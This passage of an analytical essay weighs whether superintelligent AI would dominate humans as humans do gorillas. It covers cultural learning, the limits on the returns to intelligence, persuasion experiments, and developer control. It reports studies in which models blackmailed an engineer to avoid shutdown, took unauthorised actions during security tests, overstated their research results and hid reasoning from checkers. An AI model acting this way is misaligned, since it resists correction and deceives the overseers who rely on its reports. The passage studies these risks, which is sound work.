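If AI systems are better than us at passing on knowledge, that might be another large step. A participant in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* thinks they very likely will be, but doubts that this would matter as much as being able to pass on knowledge at all. The participant admits that the doubt may come from a failure to imagine what such systems could do. Chimpanzees give some reason to question the doubt, because they also pass on some skills, and our doing so far better has made an enormous difference.

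### Whether we could understand any other mind

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that has an explanation. He draws on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that there is likewise no higher level of mind than one that can create explanations. In his view, an AI might think faster or remember more, but people could use technology to do the same.

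Vinding quotes Hanson's remark about goldfish, which rests on a similar idea, though Hanson adds that understanding another mind also depends on how much one knows about minds in general. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines a star surrounded by computers that use all its light. We can already calculate the limits of what such an object could compute, and game theory suggests that the programs inside it would compete for resources.

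Deutsch's claim goes beyond the fact about computers. A system that is universal in one respect may not be universal in others. For example, a number system that can express every whole number may have no way to write a half. We also might not notice if there were ideas we could never have.

Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand something in principle, doing so can take far too long to be useful. A single modern AI chip can do about 10^15 simple calculations in a second. A person doing one calculation per second with a pencil would need about 32 million years to do the same work. People could use computers to help, as Deutsch says, but so could the AI. Naam's forecast that programs will compete for resources is too general to show which programs will win or what they will do to us.

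Deutsch's claim, if true, rules out the most extreme kind of quality superintelligence, a mind whose ideas we could never grasp. It does not rule out speed or collective superintelligence.

### What evolution was selecting for

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reason to distrust the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution selected the ancestors of chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in their environment, not mainly for skill at making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Because natural selection had done little to improve these abilities, small changes to the brain could bring huge gains in them. Humans are also better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but the difference is much less dramatic.

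AI developers, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful. If a simple change could turn a poor AI researcher into a brilliant one, they would probably have found part of the improvement earlier. Christiano therefore expects that before an AI can do something extremely well, another will do it slightly less well, and that AI's growing power will be visible well before it is overwhelming.

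This is a strong argument against expecting AI to leap ahead as suddenly as humans seem to have done. It does not imply a limit on how powerful AI could eventually become, and Christiano's gradual path would still be very fast. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Recently, it has taken more than twenty years to double.

The argument also works only for abilities that developers are trying to improve. They might neglect an ability, as evolution did, and later discover that it matters a great deal. The ability of AI systems to build on each other's discoveries could be an example, since developers have put much of their effort into making individual models better.

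### How AI systems learn from us and from each other

Unlike Alice, an AI system starts by learning from human writing, and from far more of it than any person could read. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of 150 million books. Someone who read a book every day for sixty years would finish about 22,000.

Grace notes that some human culture is unwritten. People also pick up habits by living and working with others, and a factory can contain ideas that its owner couldn't explain. An AI trained on text might miss some of this, much as Burke and Wills saw the nardoo bread without learning how to prepare it. But her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat humans at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating with each other. If so, she says, they may be in an even stronger position than the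 simple argument from individual intelligence suggests.

Ngo thinks the obvious next step after building one human-level AI is to make many copies, because copying a trained model is very cheap. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Filan, he says people underrate how much human intelligence is spread across many people through cultural evolution, and that interactions among many AIs could matter in a similar way. He imagines 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, with their computers, all running a thousand times faster. They would get through 500 years of thinking in six months, although they would find it harder to deal with the outside world. This scenario answers the Manhattan Project example better than a single artificial genius would, because it compares one society with another.

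Copying would also remove the main obstacle in Henrich's model. Human learners usually fall short of their teachers, and α measures the loss. Nothing is lost when someone duplicates a file, so a company could replace every copy of a model with the one that had learned the most, and even a small group of copies could keep a difficult skill. Combining what different copies have learned is harder. If one copy has learned chemistry and another law, duplicating either one leaves out what the other learned. The copies might have to write notes for each other or train on each other's work, which could introduce errors again.

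Copying a model preserves what it has learned, but cumulative culture also requires improving on it. To show that AI agents have cumulative culture, we would need to see groups of them improve a technique over many rounds until it was better than anything one agent could produce with the same time and computing power.

Boyd and colleagues point out that the readiness to copy that spreads useful techniques through human societies also spreads harmful ones, as long as the harm isn't obvious. A society of AI systems could have the same problem. If a company replaced every copy of a model with one that had picked up a bad habit, every copy would have that habit.

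## How far more intelligence brings more power

The returns to intelligence are the extra achievement or power that a given increase in cognitive capability brings. They would determine how much more a society of AI systems could achieve than people if it came to learn, plan and invent far better than they do. These returns vary from task to task. A brilliant chemist might need a tenth as many experiments as an average one, but both have to wait equally long for a solution to crystallise. The gorilla argument depends on returns staying high well above the human level, at least for the tasks that lead to power.

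### Intelligence, tools and groups

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that studies of AI's effects should focus on power rather than intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They treat AI as the latest of the tools that have made humans powerful, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Grace similarly argues that an AI artist in late 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a human using the image generators of 2022.

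This is a fair objection to comparing a superintelligence with an unaided person, but tools don't always keep people level with a machine. For some years after Deep Blue, a strong chess player working with an engine could beat an engine playing alone, but today the human adds almost nothing. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may become outdated in the same way. Their comparison also assumes that the AI helping people is on the side of the people it helps.

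The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that groups get most of the benefit of intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he points out that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ is more closely related to how well a country does than to what one person earns. The national figures are weak evidence about causes, because good schools and health care raise test scores and rich countries have more of both. Trevithick is a better example, since other people could use his engine whether or not he was paid.

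Patel therefore expects firms run by AI to outcompete other firms in ordinary commercial ways. He thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone. If he is right, intelligence can do more for a whole society than the weak link between IQ and power among individuals suggests.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) how a shortage of something other than intelligence can hold back a very intelligent AI, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that could limit what these copies achieve and suggests how they might get around some of them in time.

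| Limit | Example | What more intelligence could do in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace | Find laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments |
| Missing data | Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories | Help to build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Complexity and chaos | The paths of three bodies that attract each other | Predict only slightly further ahead |
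| Human institutions | Laws, habits and clinical trials | Improve the trials, or make them less necessary |
| Physical law | Nothing can travel faster than light | Nothing |

The first of these limits can matter even for a mind that thinks very fast. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend eight of them thinking and two waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish in two years and three days, about five times as fast. Thinking a million times faster would save only about three more days. If the waiting took five of the ten years, which is probably closer to the truth for drugs, faster thinking could not quite double the pace. The scientists in MIRI's imaginary nation, who think ten thousand times faster than people, would face the same problem whenever they needed an experiment.

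The fourth limit depends on the AI's motives. Amodei describes an AI that obeys the law and doesn't want to hurt anyone. An AI with other goals could skip the clinical trial, although people might then try to stop it.

Amodei still expects high returns to intelligence in biology. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, may drive more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He argues this because the same few people tend to make these discoveries, often on small budgets, and because many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.

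That delay seems to have been partly due to missing data. Several groups noticed in 2005 that parts of the bacterial DNA matched viruses, after other laboratories had sequenced enough genomes to make the comparison possible. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have guessed the answer but would have had little data to check it against. Researchers who make several discoveries may also owe some of them to a good laboratory. So Amodei's evidence suggests that more intelligence would speed up biology considerably, but his tenfold figure is a guess.

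He also expects AI to keep getting smarter after that, but each gain to have less effect, because other factors will increasingly determine the pace of progress. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts this, and asks how anyone could be confident that a given bottleneck can't be sped up or avoided. Nobody can be confident of that for most of the limits in the table, but a way around one may itself take years to build, as a particle accelerator does.

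### How fast the world has to be

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on these limits than Amodei does, and expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop. The cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but developers could not let them practise freely on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

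The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts very rapid progress, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some in ten or twenty hours. It argues that driving took AI two decades because the software needed far more examples than a person does, not because learning on real roads has to be slow. Future AI might need fewer examples. This is a good argument about driving, even though a teenager starts with sixteen years' experience of moving around the world, but it works less well for medicine. A doctor who wants to know whether patients are alive five years after a treatment has to wait five years, unless some earlier sign reliably predicts survival.

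The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users will set the pace of AI adoption in institutions. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialised software for predicting sepsis, but a survey found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without a formal decision by their employers. AI companies, governments and armed forces could also adopt a new system long before the average factory does. Their speed of adoption matters more to the gorilla argument than the factory's, because they already have much of the power a superintelligence might want to use.

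### How much room there is above humans

Even where nothing slows a mind down, a task may leave little room for improvement. Headroom is how far the best possible performance on a task exceeds the best human performance. Grace thinks there is probably a lot of headroom overall, but that it varies greatly between tasks. A machine can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, because the game is a draw if both sides play sensibly, and no one could design a fork twice as good as an ordinary one. She expects much more headroom where people use clumsy methods, such as in mental arithmetic.

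In a contest, how much one side gains by improving depends on whether its rival improves too. An advertiser who gets better at attracting customers may simply take them from a rival, who then improves and takes them back, so neither gains much. But if only one side can keep improving, its lead can grow until it wins nearly every time, as chess engines now do against people. The room for improvement that matters for power is therefore in competitive tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons research. Even a task with little room for improvement in absolute terms could produce a clear winner.

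In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three reasons why human performance reaches a limit. In chess, we can't calculate enough. In writing, the task itself may not allow anyone to do much better. In medical research, we don't know enough and have to run trials to find out. Extra intelligence helps most with the first limit, and Narayanan thinks "most tasks aren't like chess". But hardly any task has only one of these limits. Medical researchers, for example, also have to choose which trials to run, and their choices may be far from the best possible.

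The essay *The Power of Intelligence* questions whether a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power, but accepts that it is "a bit suspicious" to assume that humans are already near the limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the ceiling for AI may depend on how far people can keep increasing the computing power that it uses effectively. Both points are about how capable a mind could become, which is a separate question from how much it could do with that capability.

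Prediction has a stricter limit in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts illustrates this in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). Suppose each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by five. If you misjudge the starting point by the width of an atom, your prediction will be off by more than two centimetres after 12 bounces, nearly the width of the ball. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would let you predict only about four more bounces. For the same reason, Grace doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

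A superintelligence might not need to predict a chaotic system to get the result it wants. A pinball player who wants the ball in a particular hole could open the machine and put it there. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a very intelligent AI is more likely to find a way around limits such as chaos than to break them. For example, a hacker who can't break a code can trick someone into revealing the password. Chaos is a bigger obstacle to a long, detailed plan that depends on how thousands of people will react. An AI would probably do better with a plan it could correct as events unfolded, but it would then have to wait for those events.

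### Luuk's model of discovery

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, has tried to work out how much intelligence can speed up discovery when every idea needs a test. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Luuk imagines a searcher who faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are productive. The searcher's intelligence, b, is a number from 0 to 1. With probability b, the searcher picks out the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise the searcher picks at random, and succeeds with probability r. The chance that any one pick is productive is therefore

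b + (1 − b)r.

If half the hypotheses are productive, a highly intelligent searcher (b = 0.9) succeeds 95% of the time and an ordinary one (b = 0.1) 55% of the time, so the intelligent one is only about 1.7 times as fast. If one hypothesis in twenty is productive, they succeed 90.5% and 14.5% of the time, and the speed-up is about 6.2. As productive hypotheses become rarer still, random picks stop helping either searcher, and the speed-up approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it, however hard the problem is.

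Luuk also ran a simulation in which searchers looked for 100 real hypotheses among 900 useless ones. They could test some of the real ones only after confirming others, just as a biologist has to know what a gene does before testing a drug that acts on it. Each test took 1 unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version, where the hypotheses also interacted in more complicated ways. The table gives the average time a searcher took to make all the progress available.

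| Intelligence (b) | Digital domain | Physical domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| 1.0 | 9.4 | 902 |

The perfect searcher made about nine tests in each domain, and the ordinary one nearly ninety. Perfect judgement avoided about eighty wasted tests, but the searcher still had to make the nine that led to progress. In the physical domain, this made the work almost ten times as fast. Moving the ordinary searcher from the physical domain to the digital one made its work about 97 times as fast, mainly because Luuk had made digital tests a hundred times quicker. The ordinary searcher in the digital domain therefore finished almost ten times sooner than the perfect searcher in the physical one.

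Luuk points out that a large advantage need not mean rapid progress. In an easier version with no useless hypotheses, the ordinary searcher took 22 units of time and the intelligent one took about 12. Adding three useless hypotheses for every real one raised the ordinary searcher's time to 98 but the intelligent one's only to 13, so the intelligent searcher's lead grew mainly because the ordinary one slowed down.

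This is a good objection to the idea that a superintelligence would transform the physical world within days. It is a weaker objection to the gorilla argument, which depends only on a superintelligence having an advantage over humans. If two sides are racing to develop the same weapon and one needs a year while the other needs eight, the faster side will probably win, even though a year is a long time.

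### Why the cap is nine

The cap follows from two of Luuk's assumptions. One is that b can't exceed 1. When productive hypotheses are very rare, an ordinary searcher with b = 0.1 needs ten tests on average to find one, while a perfect searcher needs one test, the minimum. The other is that a test takes equally long for everyone, so searchers can save time only by avoiding useless tests. A perfect searcher can therefore be at most ten times as fast as the ordinary one, and a searcher with b = 0.9 at most nine times.

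The number nine therefore depends on where Luuk places people on the scale. If the ordinary searcher's b were 0.009, the cap would be 100. The simulated speed-up in the physical domain was 55. Nobody has measured b for real scientists. It is probably much lower in a confusing new field than in one where everybody agrees on the next experiment, so the possible gain could be much bigger in the new field.

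Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster. If the perfect searcher first spends 300 units developing an instrument that cuts each physical test from 100 units to 10, the nine tests take 90 units and the whole project takes 390 instead of about 900. That is 22 times as fast as the ordinary searcher with the old equipment, far beyond the cap. Luuk replies that the new instrument must itself be tested at the old speed, which the 300 units account for. Testing at the old speed sets a minimum time for the first improvement but not for later ones.

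If the nine useful tests didn't depend on each other, a laboratory could run them all at once in 100 units. Amodei thinks many biological discoveries are independent in this way, whereas Luuk stresses those that have to come in sequence. But an ordinary searcher with enough laboratories could also run all ninety tests at once and finish just as soon. Plentiful, cheap testing can therefore speed up a project while making intelligence less of an advantage.

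The model also assumes that the right hypothesis is already in the pool. It therefore leaves out Einstein's main achievement, which was to think of ideas that other physicists had not. Luuk replies to people who put their faith in reasoning that even a correct idea may need confirming. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. But engineers can often use a theory before anyone has confirmed every part of it, as they did when they built computers without waiting for the Higgs boson to be detected.

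### What ribosomes suggest

Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Grace's doubts about headroom on social media that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". A ribosome, found in every living cell, joins amino acids in the order a genetic message specifies. The chain folds into a protein, which might digest food, carry oxygen or help to build another ribosome. Companies already sell DNA made to order, and bacteria will turn it into protein, but people mostly don't know which sequence to order. Soares's point is that someone who could work that out would gain remarkable abilities using equipment that already exists.

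Ribosomes show that physics allows tiny machines that can help make copies of themselves from common materials. Human engineers are far from matching them, so at least one technology that could bring power has a lot of room to improve. But ribosomes don't show that thinking alone could produce those improvements. Evolution produced ribosomes without thinking, through a huge number of trials in which each organism lived or died, and this fits Luuk's view of discovery at least as well as Soares's.

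The main question is how many of those trials a good enough mind could replace. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, suggests that such a mind could replace a great many. It can predict in minutes a shape that might take a laboratory months or years to determine. But it learned to do this from well over a hundred thousand shapes that researchers had worked out by experiment over several decades. A superintelligence might learn as much from fewer examples, though we don't know how few would be enough.

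### Fast gains where thinking is the bottleneck

Mathematics comes closest to being a field where only thinking matters, because a computer can check a finished proof without any experiment. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. This decades-old problem asks whether every rule of a certain kind for transforming a space with infinitely many dimensions keeps the points in some smaller part of the space within that part. When a globe spins, for example, the points on its axis stay on the axis. The paper proved that the answer is no by constructing a rule with no such part. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

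Code-breaking is similar, since an attacker can usually test an idea by calculation. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature system that was a candidate to become a US standard. Experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years. The model took 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and its attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would cut the attacker's work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

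The two years and the 60 hours aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers had other work and nobody has counted the hours they spent on HAWK. Still, within days a model found something important that capable people had missed.

Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception to the argument about tests, but adds that a theorem gives nobody control over anything physical until someone uses it. This is true of the invariant subspace problem, and it was true of the attack on HAWK, since no one had yet deployed the scheme. But in cryptography the step from an idea to power can be very short. If software companies had been using HAWK to sign their updates, an attacker who could forge those signatures might have been able to install software on other people's computers.

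### Slower gains where the world has to answer

Designing proteins involves both thinking and laboratory work. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models designed new proteins to attach to particular target molecules. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, although specialised biology models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The news site UA.News reports that about 11% of the designs bound their targets (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026).

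So about eight in nine designs failed, and the researchers had to make the proteins to find out which. But a random sequence would almost never work, so the models had already made an enormous number of tests unnecessary. Testing the failures also needn't take long. If each design had an independent 11% chance of success, a laboratory that made 20 at once would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. But binding is only the first step towards a medicine or a weapon, and the later steps take longer because they involve cells, animals and people.

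AI research is harder to classify. It happens on computers, but testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes time and money. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

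The models may have had a low b, in Luuk's terms, and picked poor ideas to test, so this result doesn't show that slow experiments were the obstacle. If poor ideas were the problem, a better model could improve a lot without faster experiments. The overstated reports suggest another problem, since a researcher who misjudges an experiment learns less from it. The test does show that a model can excel at mathematics and still be weak at a kind of research that matters to its developers.

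### Persuasion

An AI that could persuade people to do things would have less need to act on the physical world itself. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that humans are already close to the limit at persuasion. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, and made a similar prediction about forecasting political events.

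*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, suggests there is more room to improve on human persuasion than predicted. AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because people who give to charity are often glad they did. But canvassers persuade strangers for a living, so it is hard to believe they were already near the limit if AI could raise almost three times as much.

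A second experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, the chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which it argued openly.

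The same kind of system was therefore powerful in one setting and nearly useless in another. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up and couldn't press its case too hard, so it may have had few chances to persuade. An AI hiding its aims would face similar restrictions. If it argued openly, it could change more minds, but people would know what it was arguing for and could warn each other. Changing someone's opinion of an economic policy is also much easier than persuading a bank employee to transfer money or a soldier to disobey an order, and neither experiment tested that harder kind of persuasion.

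## Why goals, control and starting position also decide the outcome

Suppose a machine is as far ahead of people, in the abilities that bring power, as people are ahead of gorillas. Whether people would lose control would still depend on the machine's goals, how well its makers have shaped it, what each side starts with, and who else is involved.

### What the machine wants

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as most people want to be happy but want money only for what it buys. The thesis rests on the idea that intelligence helps an agent work out what is true and what its actions would cause, and that the same knowledge can serve opposite ends, as when a doctor and a poisoner learn from the same toxicology book. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence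 wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could fully understand that people find this pointless and still have no reason to stop.

A machine might know that killing is wrong and still kill, since people often do things they know are wrong. Someone who believes in objective moral truths might reply that a mind clever enough to master physics would also discover that killing is wrong. That reply works only if knowing a moral truth would make any mind act on it, and we have little reason to think so. The thesis has some exceptions, but they don't rule out a brilliant machine with terrible goals. One exception is that a worm can't want to prove a theorem, because it can't form the idea of one.

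The thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect bad goals rather than good ones. MIRI also claims that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that those goals are very likely to be wrong. Grace doubts both claims. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to do it. Other systems might care only about the near future, like a chess player who wants to win her current timed game and so has no reason to save up for better coaching. As for wrong goals, people's values already differ, and an AI whose values differed from yours about as much as your neighbour's do might be no worse than your neighbour.

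Grace's examples show that a system can be capable without seeking power. But a list of fixed responses can't run a long project or get around an unexpected obstacle, and companies will pay for systems that can. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A system that makes plans has a reason to stop people from interfering with them.

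Gorillas are good evidence that goals matter, because some populations are growing while others shrink, even though the intelligence gap with humans is the same for all of them. Western lowland gorillas are declining, mostly because people don't much care what happens to them. In the Virunga mountains, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016. Rangers there remove snares, vets treat injured gorillas, and tourists pay a lot to see them.

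A tiny share of a powerful species' attention can be enough to save a weaker one. A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might leave us enough to live well, if doing so took few of its resources. But the mountain gorillas had no say in where their park ends. If a superintelligence treated us as the rangers treat them, we would survive but not be in control.

### Who shaped the machine

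Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and what powers to give them. Carlsmith thinks this difference is a more important flaw in the comparison with chimpanzees than the problem mice pose for it.

This is a real difference, but it helps only if people's control is good enough, which Carlsmith treats as a further question. He finds the comparison between evolution and AI training "somewhat sobering". For millions of years, evolution favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants, yet people went on to invent contraception. Like evolution, developers reward behaviour without directly choosing the motives that produce it.

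Several studies from 2026 tested how much control developers have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Anthropic models from misbehaving in invented scenarios. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to stop him from shutting it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22% of the time across three scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

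Training on less similar material worked even better. Conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour as much as a set of temptation scenarios 28 times as large, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

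If teaching a model about giving advice can change how it acts under pressure, developers can influence AI in a way that chimpanzees never could influence us. But developers could also easily misjudge whether training has worked. Training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test results but not the results of the broader audit. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

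Other teams have had mixed results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour the researchers had used earlier. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a similar method tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. But Kutasov and colleagues had found that the effects of their documents survived later training. The teams used different models and documents, so both findings may be right, but developers can't yet predict which effects will last.

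Developers can more easily correct faults they already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This approach requires that someone has already noticed the fault.

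Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who check its written reasoning may miss more.

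In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported four incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems or the live internet during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The testers had deliberately turned off some safeguards, but no developer had wanted the models to have those faults.

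Researchers disagree even about how well aligned current models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Redwood Research, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, complains that models sometimes convince reviewers they have accomplished something when they haven't. Both could be right, since a model might give good moral advice and still exaggerate its own work.

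A larger gap would make it harder for developers to find out whether they had designed an AI that would treat people well. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely test a superintelligence by giving it a chance to seize power. They have to watch it in safe situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, but this kind of generalisation has been unreliable so far. People are in a better position than the chimpanzees were because we design the more intelligent mind, but we can't yet count on it to treat us well.

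### Money, rights and trust

People also start with nearly all the money, land, weapons and legal rights. Grace lists money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty among the things that help people gain power, and doesn't see why intelligence should outweigh them. She thinks the argument for AI risk mixes up two claims. The first, that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even larger share of it later, is plausible. The gorilla argument requires the second, that whoever is more intelligent will gain ground on a rival who has more of everything else, which is much less obvious.

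A simple calculation shows when that claim would be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems own 1% of the world's wealth and people own 99%, and that people's wealth grows by 3% a year. If the AI systems' wealth grows by a rate *g*, they will catch up after

ln(99) / ln((1 + *g*)/1.03) years.

At 10% a year, this takes about 70 years, and at 50% it takes about 12. Being richer at the start gives people more time but doesn't save them if the other side keeps growing faster. Greater intelligence could bring faster growth through better investments or inventions.

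But the calculation assumes that AI systems keep what they earn. Grace expects that they mostly won't receive wages, because they will work without pay, and that their human owners will get the profits. AI systems without legal rights will also find it harder to trade or take part in politics. And an employer who can't check what an AI values may prefer a person with good software, even if the AI would do the job slightly better.

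These are substantial obstacles for an AI that is only a little more capable than people. A much more capable one might not need to own anything, just as a pension fund manager decides where billions go without owning them. In one of Grace's own examples, an AI that writes advertisements does its job but slips in material that serves its own aims. She also imagines persuasive AI systems winning support by claiming to be an oppressed minority. Allies can supply what a newcomer lacks, as the Tlaxcalans did for Cortés. So keeping the legal rights may not be enough if people leave most of the decisions to AI.

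### Whether the argument would also condemn corporations

Grace also objects that the case for AI risk proves too much, because the same argument can be made about corporations. Corporations pursue goals that are not quite ours, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. By this reasoning, we should expect corporations to destroy humanity or gradually take control of the future. They do cause problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end the human race. Kuipers (2012) calls corporations intelligent agents and thinks we should work out their rights and responsibilities. He considers the risk of robots taking over very small.

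Soares replied to Grace that "humans can't stack into superintelligent corps", but that if they could, we would indeed have to give those corporations the right values. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that corporations are superhuman only at work they can divide among many people.

Grace had expected an answer like this. If corporations are safe because they aren't clever enough, or because the people in them hold them back, she thinks defenders of the argument about AI should state that in the argument. This is reasonable, and they can do it. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that her objections either have answers already or disappear if we change the argument slightly. Here, the change would be to limit the argument to systems that far surpass people even at work that can't be divided, and that don't need people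 to carry out their decisions. Carlsmith notes that human abilities limit today's corporations and human values guide them, and that neither would be true in the same way of a corporation without humans.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. Governments have killed tens of millions of people and built nuclear weapons that could kill far more, so the record of human organisations is less reassuring than Grace's comparison suggests.

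Some companies have behaved like governments in places where nobody could stop them. In the early nineteenth century, the British East India Company had an army of about a quarter of a million men and ruled much of India. It never ruled Britain, where Parliament was stronger, and in 1858 Parliament took its territories away. The company probably obeyed at home because of Parliament's power more than its own good intentions, but a superintelligence might not face any stronger power.

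### One system, many systems, or people with tools

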